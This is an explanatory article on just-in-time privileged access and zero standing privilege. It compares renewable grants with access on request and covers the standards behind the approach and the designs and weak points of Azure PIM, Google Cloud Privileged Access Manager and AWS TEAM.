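# Just-in-time access and zero standing privilege as alternatives to renewable grants

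## Standing rights, renewable grants and access on request

Just-in-time access grants powerful rights on computer systems only when a task requires them. A person or program requests a right for a stated need, receives it for a limited time, and loses it automatically afterwards. Zero standing privilege is the goal that no account holds any privilege between tasks. Both are alternatives to an older arrangement in which administrators keep their rights all year and someone renews them at intervals.

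An account is the identity under which a system recognises a person or a program. A privilege is a right to do something that most accounts cannot do, such as changing other accounts or deleting a database, and a role is a named bundle of rights that an organisation can attach to an account in one step. For example, a database administrator at an insurance company has the administrator role on the customer database because she occasionally has to restore a backup or change the structure of a table. The role stays active even while she is asleep. This makes it a standing privilege, meaning one that can be used at any time, whether or not any work requires it.

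The role lapses at the end of each quarter unless her manager extends it, so it is also a renewable grant, a right with an end date that a person or a program extends at intervals. The end date reduces the risk less than it seems to. If she needs the role for twelve hours in a quarter of about 2,160 hours, it serves no purpose more than 99 per cent of the time. During those unused hours, anyone who takes over her account, or any faulty script that runs under it, can delete the customer database.

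How often attackers exploit standing privileges is hard to measure. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, reported that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51 per cent in 2020, and concluded that intruders increasingly abuse real accounts instead of breaking software. These figures cover only the company's own detections, and an attack without malware need not involve an administrator's account. They are therefore better evidence of the direction of the trend than of the share of attacks that standing privileges make possible.

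### How a renewal comes to nothing

Organisations set end dates on access rights so that forgotten rights expire on their own and so that someone has to decide periodically whether each holder still needs access. Both purposes can fail even when the records look perfect.

Renewable grants can fail when software renews them without anyone reviewing them. A company's identity system might extend every role whose holder is still on the payroll, or a review tool might count a manager's silence as consent. In either case, the grant has an end date but never expires. Automatic renewal can be useful if the program checks something relevant, such as whether an administrator has used the role in the past three months. It becomes a problem when the condition for renewal is unrelated to need. For example, an administrator's continued employment is not evidence that she needs to be able to delete customer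 records this quarter.

The other kind of failure involves a human reviewer. In an access review, the manager receives a quarterly list of his staff and their roles and has to confirm or remove each entry. The list may run to two hundred lines, many of them with names like "DBO_PRD2" that mean nothing to him. He will hear within the day if he removes a role that someone needs, but probably never if he leaves one that nobody needs. So he selects the whole list and confirms it. Approving without examining, whatever the cause, is called rubber-stamping. One possible cause is habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt, but an illegible list or a wish not to hold up a colleague would have the same result.

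Renewals that managers approve without reading need a different fix from renewals that happen automatically. Training managers to read more carefully has no effect on an automatic renewal, because no manager sees it. Turning off automatic renewal helps only if whoever then receives the request reads it. In both cases, the right stays in place by default when nobody thinks about the grant.

### Asking instead of renewing

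Just-in-time access reverses that default. *What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM explainer by Badman and Kosinski (2026), describes it as a model that gives human and nonhuman identities permissions to specific resources only when they need them, for a limited time, and revokes them automatically when the task is done. The insurance company's administrator would no longer hold the role, only eligibility, which is the right to request it. When she needs to do a restore, she requests the role and says what it is for, and an approver, who may be a person or a program, grants or refuses the request. If the request is granted, activation (many products call it elevation) turns her eligibility into a usable privilege, which the system withdraws after an activation window of perhaps an hour. In the best case she receives only the task scope, the permissions that this restore needs.

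If nobody does anything, she has no power over the database. With twelve windows of an hour each, the dangerous right exists for twelve hours of the quarter instead of 2,160. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because an intruder who controls her account can also try to make the request, and an inattentive approver may let it through. *Just-in-time privileged access management*, a recommendation of the technique by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an automated workflow with a "lightweight" approval step. A light step makes the method tolerable to people who have work to do, but much of the protection depends on that step.

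Just-in-time access is a method that an organisation applies to one right at a time, whereas zero standing privilege is a goal for every account it has. People often use the two terms interchangeably. The insurance company could put all its human administrators on just-in-time access and still be far from zero standing privilege, because the program that makes the nightly backup logs in with the password of a permanent administrator account.

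Access granted on request is just-in-time only if it is also withdrawn. If an administrator requests a role, her manager approves it after careful thought, and the role then stays on her account until she retires, she has a standing privilege. The company has achieved neither just-in-time access nor its goal, zero standing privilege.

### Where the ideas come from

Just-in-time access and zero standing privilege rest on an older principle, least privilege. Jerome Saltzer, who worked on an early shared computer system called Multics, published five design principles for security in 1974, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial that engineers still cite, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It set out eight principles, including least privilege, which says that every program and every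 user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A permanent role exceeds that set whenever its holder is doing a job that doesn't require the role.

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the tutorial's eight principles, a system should begin from no access and require a reason to permit it. Renewable grants give up that default. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". The approver in a just-in-time system is a prescript in this sense. So was the manager with his list of two hundred lines, and his case shows that people given an opportunity for judgment do not always use it.

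Badman and Kosinski observe that most people think of least privilege as a matter of scope, meaning how much an account can reach, and pay less attention to how long it can reach it. Older commercial tools for privileged access management (PAM) have the same gap. They lock powerful passwords in a vault, lend them out and record what borrowers do, but the accounts behind the passwords keep their privileges the whole time.

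*Magic Quadrant for Privileged Access Management*, a survey of vendors by Gartner, a research firm whose reports influence what large organisations buy, estimated in December 2018 that fewer than a quarter of enterprises with PAM tools emphasised just-in-time over long-term privileged access. It predicted that more than half would do so by 2022. The phrase "zero standing privileges" appears in a Gartner report of 6 September 2019 by Felix Gaehtgens, Abhyuday Data and Michael Kelley, *Remove Standing Privileges Through a Just-in-Time PAM Approach*. A press release from Remediant (2019), a vendor that the report cites, quotes it as calling zero standing privileges "the purest form of JIT" and advising security leaders to implement them "through a just-in-time model". The second quotation treats zero standing privileges as the goal and just-in-time access as the method.

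Gartner may have coined the term, but this is less certain than vendors tend to suggest on their pages. In the same press release, Remediant's founder claimed to have built the company on a zero standing privilege model from the start. He had an obvious interest in being first, but his claim suggests that sellers as well as analysts were using the phrase.

The meaning of zero standing privilege has since become stricter, at least at Gartner. A typical product attaches the administrator's account to an existing database role for an hour and then detaches it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists as a myth the idea that this amounts to zero standing privileges. Its *Zero Standing Privileges ZSP Vendor Myths vs Reality* says very few vendors can create privileges on the spot and remove them after use. Data, Mezzera and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *Magic Quadrant for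 Privileged Access Management*, where Gartner's definition requires the system to create new permissions and roles when a user needs access and delete them after the session.

Under the plainer definition, the administrator meets the goal either way, because her account holds no privileges between tasks. Under the stricter one, she does not meet it as long as the system contains a ready-made role with full power over the database that someone could join. Such a role also tends to be broader than any single task requires, because its designer had to allow for all of them. The plainer definition is more useful for judging what a stolen account can do at a given moment, while the stricter one covers dangers that remain when no account holds any privileges.

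Adoption has been slower than forecast. Bitpipe (2020), a library of trade papers, summarised a Gartner report as predicting that 40 per cent of privileged access activity would use zero standing privileges by 2022. More recently, Digital IT News' *Just 1% of Organizations Fully Adopt Just-in-Time Privileged Access* reported that result from a vendor's survey of 500 respondents in the United States. The two figures measure different things, since an organisation could run most of its privileged work on request without having fully adopted just-in-time access. The vendor also sells such access, so it has reason to publicise a low figure. Even so, a figure of one per cent makes it unlikely that standing privileges have largely disappeared.

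### What standards bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance federal agencies follow and many companies borrow, sets out much the same principle under the name least privilege. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last amended August 2025) includes it as control AC-6. The control allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", as quoted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. An assigned task can be defined broadly, however, so a company could argue that looking after the database is the administrator's assigned task all year and that her permanent role therefore complies.

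NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) leaves less room for that argument. Zero trust treats every request as if an attacker were already inside the network. One of its tenets is to grant access to each resource per session, with the least privileges needed to complete the task, after evaluating the requester. But NIST adds that the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently", not directly before the session, and it calls its tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully implement. Each organisation therefore has to decide how recent the evaluation must be, which is much the same question that separates a renewal from a request.

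The *Zero Trust Maturity Model*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes four stages of progress. The *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, applies those stages to access. The lowest stage is permanent access with periodic review. The second is access that expires, with automated review. The third is access by need and by session, and the highest is automated just-in-time access that covers only the individual action and resource. Renewable grants therefore rank above permanent rights and below access on request. The order reflects expert judgment rather than a measurement of breaches, and CISA presents its model as one of many roadmaps. The order also assumes that grants actually expire. If software renews every grant without anyone noticing, an organisation at the second stage has the same rights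 in force as one at the lowest.

These distinctions affect how operators can stop an AI agent, a program that decides and acts towards a goal with limited human supervision. An agent with a standing key can keep acting until someone finds the key and revokes it. If the agent has no access between tasks and no other way in, its operators can stop it by granting no more access, and any access it still has expires at the end of the current window.

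NIST has not yet said how to arrange this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. This unpredictability is a particular problem for just-in-time access, because an approver cannot limit a grant to what a task needs if nobody knows that in advance. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper.

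NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed use cases as of October 2026. (The name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The only draft overlay there is an annotated outline for predictive AI.

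## How a request becomes temporary access: Azure Privileged Identity Management

Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is Microsoft's service for just-in-time access. It is part of Entra ID, the directory where organisations that use Microsoft's cloud keep their accounts, and it covers two kinds of roles. Azure resource roles give control over what an organisation runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, such as databases and virtual machines. Directory roles give control over the accounts and settings in Entra ID.

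Suppose the insurance company runs its customer database on Azure. Azure arranges resources in nested containers. The database belongs to a resource group, which belongs to a subscription that may hold dozens of groups. Every role applies within a scope, which can be a container or a single resource. The administrator's role, Contributor, lets her manage everything within its scope. If the scope is the whole subscription, she can also manage every other system the company keeps there.

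### Four kinds of assignment

An assignment gives an account a role within a scope. In PIM, every assignment is either active or eligible. Microsoft defines an active assignment as one the holder can use without further steps, and an eligible assignment as one the holder must activate first. Either kind can be permanent or time-bound.

A permanent active assignment lets the administrator change the database at any time, with no end date. A time-bound active assignment gives her the same constant power between a start date and an end date. Her old quarterly role was a time-bound active assignment, so it was a renewable grant and also a standing privilege for as long as it ran. A permanent eligible assignment gives her no power over the database until the role is activated, but she can ask to activate it at any time. A time-bound eligible assignment lets her ask only between two dates, after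 which her eligibility comes up for renewal.

Just-in-time access needs an eligible assignment. Changing an administrator's assignment from active to eligible shortens the time she holds the role's permissions but doesn't reduce the permissions themselves. It also lets PIM require a second proof of identity when she activates the role. PIM can't require this when someone uses an active assignment, because that person is already in the role. For active assignments, PIM can require the proof only from the colleague who creates the assignment, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*.

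That colleague also chooses the kind of assignment. For an Azure resource role, a subscription administrator or someone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role on the resource makes the choice. How carefully they choose depends on the organisation. Microsoft's *Using Azure AD Privileged Identity Management for elevated access*, written when Entra ID was still called Azure AD, describes how the company required both a manager and a service owner to validate a request before an administrator made anyone eligible.

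The people who manage assignments can also turn an eligible assignment back into a permanent active one in a few clicks. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* (role-based access control) gives instructions for organisations with "process or compliance reasons" to limit PIM. It also includes a sample policy that blocks new eligible and time-bound assignments for everyone outside a list. Cost could be another reason to switch back, because people with eligible or time-bound assignments need a paid licence, whereas permanent active assignments work without PIM. Only people can have eligible assignments, because applications cannot carry out the activation steps.

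### Choosing the role, the scope and the duration

An Owner or User Access Administrator sets the rules for activating Contributor on the subscription before the administrator requests it. PIM stores these rules separately for each role and each resource, and resource groups do not inherit the subscription's settings. If an Owner requires approval for Contributor on the subscription, that requirement does not apply to a colleague who is eligible for Contributor on one resource group. If that group contains the customer database, some of the people who could delete the database would need approval first and others would not.

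A faulty import damages a table, and the administrator has to restore it. Following the steps in Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*, she opens the list of roles for which she is eligible, selects Contributor and fills in a form with a scope, start time, duration and reason. She chooses all four within the limits that the Owner has set.

If she is eligible for the whole subscription, she can narrow the request to the resource group that holds the database, as Microsoft's *Activate eligible Azure role assignments* explains. Microsoft calls requesting only the resources one needs best practice, but the step is optional. If she skips it, she receives the Contributor role on everything in the subscription, including systems unrelated to the damaged table.

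Narrowing the scope limits which resources the administrator can act on, but not what she can do to them. The Contributor role lets her restore a table but also delete the whole database, which the task does not require. To match the grant to the task, somebody would have to create a narrower role beforehand and make her eligible for it. A request submitted by a program instead of through the form can include a further condition, and Microsoft's sample request limits the role to one named storage container. An administrator dealing with a damaged table is unlikely to write such a condition by hand.

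The Owner sets the maximum duration, between 1 and 24 hours, and the administrator picks any length up to it. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, advises setting two hours for work that takes an hour and a half. According to Vanderbilt University's *How to Request Temporary Elevated Access in Azure Priviledged Identity Management (PIM)*, users there can choose any length from half an hour to eight hours. The University of Connecticut's *Managing "Just in Time" Microsoft Admin Roles via Privileged Identity Management (PIM)* gives a limit of ten hours at a time.

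Those limits are close to a working day, and the person who chooses the length has little reason to choose a short one. If the restore overruns, she has to make a second request, whereas an unused hour at the end causes her no trouble. She needs the role for twelve hours a quarter, spread over twelve tasks. With an eight-hour window for each task, the role is active for 96 hours, or about 4 per cent of the time. With 24-hour windows, it is active for 288 hours, or about 13 per cent. Someone who needs the role daily and activates it for 24 hours each morning has continuous access, which is effectively a standing privilege.

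### Proving who is asking

The Owner can require a second factor at activation, such as a confirmation on the administrator's phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. However, Microsoft says users might not be prompted for it if they signed in with strong credentials or gave a second factor earlier in the same session.

This matters most when an intruder takes over a session that is already open. Suppose the administrator signs in at eight with her password and phone, and at ten someone gains control of her browser. That person may be able to activate Contributor without the phone. The check works well against an intruder who has only her password, but much less well against one who takes over her session.

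Owners can close most of this gap with a stricter setting. Entra ID has a feature named Conditional Access, which sets rules for when people may sign in or take certain actions. An Owner can tie a role's activation to a rule that requires the administrator to prove her identity again each time she requests the role, even in the middle of a session.

Even with this setting, when someone re-authenticates to activate one role, PIM does not ask again for any other role they activate within the next ten minutes. The exemption covers Azure resource roles, directory roles and temporary group membership. It spares people repeated prompts, for instance when they must activate a group membership before they can activate the role it makes them eligible for. But an intruder in the administrator's session could wait until she re-authenticates for a minor role, then activate the most powerful role for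 which she is eligible.

The stricter setting also depends on who can edit the rule. Conditional Access Administrators and Security Administrators can change or remove its requirements, so Microsoft advises organisations to treat these administrators as highly privileged. If no Conditional Access rule exists for the role's setting, PIM falls back to requiring the ordinary second factor. This fallback does not apply when a rule exists but someone has switched it off, put it in report-only mode or exempted the user from it, so switching the rule off leaves the role less protected than deleting it.

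### Giving a reason and a ticket number

An Owner can require a written justification from the requester, but it is free text and no documented step checks its content. In Microsoft's worked example, a user gives "Activate assignment" as the reason, and PIM grants the role. Another sample request gives only the word "test". These are placeholders in technical instructions, not evidence of what administrators write at work, but they show that PIM accepts a phrase that explains nothing.

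An Owner can require a ticket number with each request, to link it to a fault or planned change recorded in a separate ticketing system. However, Microsoft describes the field as "information-only" and does not enforce any match with a ticketing system. The administrator could enter the number of a ticket that a colleague closed last year, or make one up, and PIM would accept it.

Both fields still have some value because they record a claim under the requester's name, which an approver can check before the grant or an auditor afterwards. A false ticket number is much easier to disprove than a vague reason. But nobody is required to check, and if no one compares the numbers with the tickets, the requirement blocks only requests that leave the fields blank.

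### With and without an approver

Approval is optional in PIM. Without it, only the software checks the request. In Microsoft's worked example, a user requests a directory role at 3:33:42 p.m., and the role becomes active two seconds later, for one hour, with no other person involved.

Activating a role without an approver is still safer than holding it permanently, and each activation leaves a record. Resource administrators can also receive an email when someone activates a role, although an organisation can turn these emails off. Activation without an approver cannot stop a malicious person who is entitled to activate the role, or an intruder who has passed the identity check.

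An Owner who turns on approval for an Azure resource role must name at least one approver, and Microsoft recommends at least two. Approvers don't need to hold any role, so a company can choose a team leader who understands the work but has no access to the database, or someone who doesn't know what the Contributor role permits.

When a request has two approvers, as recommended, the first to answer settles it, whether by approving or refusing, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. Microsoft says the reason for naming several approvers is to spread the workload. A second approver makes a quick answer more likely, but the requester then gets the role as soon as the less careful of the two approves, unless the other has already refused.

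Approvers receive an email with a link to the request and enter their own justification with their decision. In Microsoft's sample, the justification for approving is "Trusted User", another placeholder. It is a reason to trust the person and is unrelated to the task, so it would fit any request made in the administrator's name, including an intruder's.

An approver has 24 hours to answer, and an organisation cannot change this limit. If nobody answers, the request lapses and the administrator has to submit a new one. This hardly matters for planned maintenance, since she can ask ahead and choose a later start time. But if she needs to repair a damaged database table on a Sunday night, she could wait many hours, so an organisation that requires approval needs either an approver on call or an emergency account. Many organisations will be tempted not to require approval for the roles that people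 need in a hurry, which tend to be powerful ones.

### Using the role and losing it

Once the administrator's request succeeds, PIM gives her an active assignment within seconds. It is the same kind of assignment that a colleague with standing access has, except that it expires at the end of the window.

PIM does not repeat the activation checks when the role is used. An Owner might require her to activate Contributor from a company laptop that meets the company's security rules. Microsoft acknowledges that she can then sign in to the same account and use the role from another browser session, another location, or a device that does not meet those rules. If an intruder is already signed in to her account elsewhere, her activation on the laptop also gives the intruder the role until the window ends.

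For Azure resource roles, Microsoft's remedy is to apply the device rule to the eligible people, so that they always have to use approved devices, whether or not a role is active. This works, but the protection is no longer tied to the request. The condition on her account is permanent, and she has to meet it even on days when she doesn't need Contributor.

Access ends when the window runs out, when the administrator deactivates the role herself after at least five minutes, or when a resource administrator who thinks she should not have the role removes it. Under the IBM definition, just-in-time access ends when the task is done, but PIM does not detect when a restore is finished. If the work takes twenty minutes and she has asked for eight hours, the role stays active for the remaining seven hours and forty minutes unless someone deactivates or removes it.

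PIM removes the active assignment within seconds when an activation ends, but an application that has stored the user's role may continue to let her in. Microsoft gives no upper limit for this delay because it depends on how each application works, and suggests that signing out and in again may help with some of them. This is useful advice for an honest user whose access has not yet updated, but an intruder who wants to keep the access has no reason to sign out.

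### Directory roles

Directory roles can be more dangerous than any role on a single database, because a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can manage the role assignments of other administrators. The settings for these roles are largely the same, however. Microsoft documents the same maximum duration of one to 24 hours, the same optional approval and the same unverified ticket field. The ten-minute exemption from re-authentication also applies. One difference is that the settings apply to the role across the whole directory instead of on one resource.

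The rules for approvers differ more between Azure resource roles and directory roles. Azure resource roles have no default approvers. If an organisation requires approval for a directory role without naming approvers, everyone who is an active Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator at the time can approve by default. Microsoft also specifies that approvers of directory roles cannot approve their own requests and that programs cannot approve at all.

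An organisation can lock itself out of its own directory if it relies on the default approvers after removing its last standing administrator. Suppose it makes all its Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators eligible rather than active, and requires approval for those roles without naming approvers. Only an active administrator can then approve an activation request, and there are none, so nobody can become active. Microsoft warns of this case and recommends naming approvers and keeping emergency accounts.

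For directory roles, an organisation can better address the problem of a second device by writing two Conditional Access rules. One enforces the device requirement when an administrator activates the role, and the other enforces it when she signs in with the role active. The second rule alone would not cover activation, because she does not yet have the role when she requests it.

### How Google Cloud and AWS do it

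The two other large American cloud providers also offer temporary access, but their services differ at nearly every step. Google Cloud's service is called Privileged Access Manager. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator creates an "entitlement", a standing offer that lists who may request access, which roles they receive, the maximum duration and whose approval they need. A requester who meets the terms receives the roles for the time requested.

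AWS leaves more to the customer. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* describes two options: buying a product from a security company whose integration AWS has validated, or running TEAM (Temporary Elevated Access Management), which AWS provides as sample code that the customer must install, adapt and maintain. AWS's *TEAM Policies* explains TEAM's two sets of rules, one for who may request access and another for who may approve it. The table compares TEAM with Google's service and with PIM.

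| Service | Who can request | Who approves | Longest window | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft PIM (Azure resource roles) | People with an eligible assignment | Nobody, or the first named approver to answer | 24 hours | PIM removes the active assignment; the requester can end it early |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Accounts listed in an entitlement, including programs | Nobody, or listed approvers in one or two rounds | 7 days | The service removes the roles; the requester can end the grant early |
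| AWS TEAM | People listed in an eligibility policy, singly or as a group | Nobody, or a member of an approver group other than the requester | 8,000 hours (about 11 months) | TEAM deletes the assignment; the requester or an approver can revoke it early |

All three let a company grant access without an approver. Google's service can also require more than one approval, whereas PIM acts on the first approver's answer. According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an entitlement can require two successive rounds of approval with up to five approvals in each, and a single refusal ends the request. This feature was still in preview, and it requires one of the higher tiers of Google's security product.

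Google also lets a program act as approver, a feature likewise in preview. Google Cloud suggests using one to check the ticket in the customer's ticketing system before granting access. This would fix the weakness of PIM's ticket field if the customer builds the check and it tests more than whether the ticket exists, because anyone who can open a ticket could pass a check for an open ticket number.

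The services also behave differently when approvers are missing. If a company requires approval in TEAM but its approver group has no members, TEAM does not accept requests for that account. In Google's service, if an entitlement needs more approvals than there are people in the approver group, every request stays pending. Both designs fail closed, which protects the database but inconveniences the person who has to repair it.

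Withdrawing access in AWS leaves a gap similar to the one left by stored roles in PIM. TEAM removes the administrator's permissions at the end of the window, but AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* warns that a session she opened just before the end might stay valid beyond it. Session length is a separate setting, one hour by default, so a one-hour window can give nearly two hours of access. Google Cloud attaches a time condition to the temporary role as well as removing it, though access changes still take time to spread through the system. Google also warns that its temporary-access service might not work as expected if another tool edits the same role.

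By default, TEAM's records include management events, such as changes to a database's configuration, but not data events, which are operations on the data itself. An auditor reviewing an access window after it closes might therefore learn that the administrator changed a storage setting but not which customer files she read. AWS advises customers to consider recording more if their auditing rules require it.

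The maximum access periods vary widely, which affects whether access on request differs from a renewable grant. PIM requires a new activation at least every 24 hours. Google's maximum lets an administrator keep a role continuously by requesting it every Monday morning. In TEAM, a company can set the maximum anywhere from one hour to 8,000, and if someone belongs to several groups with different limits, AWS applies the longest. An administrator with an 8,000-hour grant could keep control of the customer database for about eleven months on a single approval. Under the insurance company's old quarterly system, her manager would have had to renew the role at least three times in that period.

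## What stays permanent when access is temporary

Even when each grant lasts only an hour or two, just-in-time access depends on some permanent privileges. Some people must be eligible to request access, others must be able to change the rules, and the service that assigns roles needs privileges of its own. Many programs also keep permanent access because they cannot request it. Just-in-time access therefore reduces permanent privilege, but it also moves some of it to places that access reviews may not cover.

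### How much exposure disappears

Just-in-time access greatly reduces the hours that a seldom-used role is usable. In a quiet quarter, the insurance company's database administrator might need the Contributor role three times, for two hours each. If she holds it for the whole 90 days, it is usable for 2,160 hours. Activating it only when she needs it reduces that to 6 hours, or 0.28 per cent of the quarter.

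The risk of accidents falls by about as much. A faulty script that runs under her account at a random moment will almost always lack the permissions to damage the database, and it won't request them.

The figure understates the risk from intruders, because it describes a single random moment and intruders can wait. Suppose someone takes over one of her open sessions but cannot activate anything. PIM gives the role to every session in which she is signed in, so the intruder gets it too when she next activates it for a restore. If her three activations fall at random times in the quarter, the chance that at least one overlaps with a week-long intrusion is about 22 per cent. For a thirty-day intrusion, it is about 70 per cent.

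If the company requires no approver, an intruder who passes the identity check can activate the role at any hour of the quarter without waiting for its holder, so the role is about as available as it was before. If the company requires an approver, the protection depends on how likely that person is to refuse a false request. So the 0.28 per cent applies fully only to an intruder who can neither activate the role nor stay until its holder does.

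### Eligibility as a standing right

The administrator holds the role only temporarily but stays eligible for it all quarter. In its definition of an eligible assignment, Microsoft says there is "no difference in the access given" compared with a permanent assignment, except that some people do not need the access all the time. An eligible account is therefore nearly as attractive to a thief as a permanently privileged one, unless the activation step would stop the thief.

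This matters because organisations may grant eligibility more freely, since it looks harmless. Suppose the company replaces five permanent Contributors with thirty eligible ones, each of whom activates the role for six hours a quarter. The time that accounts hold the role, combined across accounts, falls from 10,800 hours a quarter to 180, a drop of more than 98 per cent. But the number of accounts a thief could use to get the role rises from five to thirty. If activation doesn't require an approver, the company may not be safer against a thief who can pass the identity check.

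An auditor can easily miss people who are eligible for access but have not activated it. According to Microsoft, no single command in PowerShell, its command-line tool, lists both eligible assignments and active ones with an end date. An auditor who runs only the command for active assignments could report that almost nobody has privileged access to the customer database, even though thirty people could activate it within a minute.

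### Renewal one level up

If the administrator's eligibility has an end date, people still have to do the quarterly renewal that just-in-time access was meant to replace, but they renew eligibility instead of the access itself.

For directory roles, Microsoft's PIM emails the holder and the administrators 14 days before an assignment ends, one day before, and when it expires. During the last 14 days, the holder can select "Extend" and give a reason. The assignment stays visible for up to 30 days after expiry, and the holder can ask to renew it during that time. Either request goes to a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, who approves or denies it and can record a justification. Microsoft tells these administrators that they need not manage expiry dates themselves and can wait for requests to arrive "for simple approval or denial".

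Approving an eligibility renewal is close to the routine click that made the old access renewals worthless, but the default is better. Eligibility lapses if nobody requests or approves its renewal, whereas a review tool that treats no response as approval would have kept it. A careless approval also does less harm, because it restores only the right to request access.

Both advantages have exceptions. An administrator can extend an assignment without a request from its holder or anyone's approval, although PIM notifies the other administrators afterwards. When approving an extension, the administrator can also change the assignment from eligible to active. Microsoft suggests this for someone who needs access for a single task, perhaps for a day. If the administrator sets the end date a year ahead instead, someone who previously had to request access will have standing privilege for that year.

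If a group is eligible for a role, its members never see the "Extend" link for that assignment, so an administrator has to decide for all of them at once. One approval might cover forty people, including several who have changed jobs.

An organisation can avoid this cycle by making eligibility permanent, but nothing then prompts anyone to ask whether the holder still needs it. Some form of periodic check therefore seems unavoidable, although just-in-time access reduces the damage a poor check can do. In its older account of how it ran PIM internally, Microsoft described regular re-attestation of elevated roles, in which somebody reconfirms that each holder needs them.

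### The power to edit the rules

An Owner of the insurance company's subscription can turn off the approval requirement for Contributor, lengthen the window to 24 hours, or give an account the role permanently. PIM has a setting that forbids permanent assignments to a role, but Owners control that setting too, so the rules restrict Owners much less than they restrict the database administrator.

Google's service has the same weakness. According to Google Cloud, a person who manages entitlements needs permission to change the access policy of the organisation, folder or project concerned, which determines who holds which roles there. That person could therefore skip the entitlement and add a permanent role directly.

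Groups can also let people get around time limits. An organisation can attach a role to a group and use PIM to give people temporary membership. Microsoft's *Extend or renew PIM for groups assignments* notes that administrators and group owners can also manage the group through other interfaces, "overriding changes made in Microsoft Entra PIM". A team leader who owns the group could add a colleague from the ordinary membership page to save time, and the colleague would keep the role until someone noticed.

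The company can make its Owners eligible as well, so that they have to activate their role before changing any rules. This is worth doing, since people edit rules far less often than they restore tables. The problem remains, though, because someone must then control who is eligible to be an Owner. PIM itself also keeps some power in place at the top of the directory, since its listed features include preventing the removal of the last active Global Administrator and the last active Privileged Role Administrator. Microsoft separately warns about organisations locking themselves out, so it would be unwise to rely on this feature alone to prevent this.

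### The service that hands out roles

PIM can put the administrator into a role only because PIM has permission to assign roles. In Azure it acts through its own account, MS-PIM. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot access to Azure resources denied in Privileged Identity Management*, this account "should always have" the User Access Administrator role. If someone removes that role by accident, Owners can still see their resources in PIM but cannot make anyone eligible. Microsoft advises giving the role back, for the whole subscription or a larger container above it.

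User Access Administrator is more powerful than Contributor in one respect, because its holder can give roles to other accounts. If a company takes Contributor away from all staff but keeps a permanent account with User Access Administrator, that account could still give Contributor to anyone.

Google's equivalent, called a service agent, also needs a permanent role. If a customer grants that role for the whole organisation, every folder and project inside inherits it. Google Cloud tells customers to exempt the agent from their deny policies, which block an action whatever roles an account holds, because such a policy could stop the agent from working. The exemption also removes one of the customer's strongest general safeguards from the account that grants access.

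These accounts are harder to steal than an employee's password, because no one signs in with them day to day and the cloud provider runs the service behind them. Replacing dozens of standing administrators with one such account is usually worthwhile, but it concentrates the risk. Microsoft warns in its cloud security benchmark that attackers who compromise management and security systems "can immediately weaponize them" against the assets those systems control. Customers of AWS's TEAM carry more of this risk, since they install and maintain the software that assigns the roles.

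### Accounts that cannot ask

PIM does not allow eligible assignments for programs, so the insurance company's nightly backup cannot request its role. The nearest substitute is an active assignment with an end date, which is a renewable grant. If the date passes unnoticed, the backup fails that night, so the company has a strong incentive to extend the grant automatically or set no end date.

In Google's service, programs can request roles for themselves. A backup that runs for an hour each night would then hold its role for 90 hours a quarter, about 4 per cent of the time. But the program still needs a permanent credential, such as a key, to make the request. It also can't easily wait for a person to approve the request at night, so the company will probably let it activate the role without approval. A thief with the key could then activate the role at any time. The arrangement limits accidents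 and gives the company a record of each use, but it protects less well against a stolen key than one might expect from a role held only 4 per cent of the time.

Machine accounts are also numerous. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* (2026) took its headline figure from a report by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and added that organisations often leave machines' broad rights in place to keep operations running. At that ratio, a company that moved every employee to just-in-time access would change fewer than one in a hundred of its identities. The ratio doesn't measure risk, however, and most machine identities may have little power.

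### Degrees of zero

Products marketed as zero standing privilege differ in what they remove between tasks. The simplest method, which PIM and Google's service both use, temporarily assigns an account to a permanent role.

A stricter method, which Gartner's 2025 definition requires, creates the role for the session and then deletes it. To restore a damaged table, the system would write a role that permits only that restore. But the service must then determine which permissions each task needs, either itself or from a template. A template that is too broad will produce an excessive role every time, and nobody will see that role on a list between sessions because it is deleted after each one.

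The strictest method also creates the account for the session and deletes it afterwards, so there is no privileged account to steal between tasks. This also protects against the patient intruder described above. If the administrator's ordinary account never receives the role, an intruder in her ordinary session gains nothing when she starts a restore, as long as the new account's credentials do not pass through that session.

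Azure's limits make this awkward, however. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* explains that assigning a role to a newly created account sometimes fails because the region that handles the assignment has not yet received a copy of the account. Programs can work around this with an extra setting. If software deletes an account without first removing its role assignment, the assignment stays on the list under the label "Identity not found", and many such entries make a real anomaly harder to spot.

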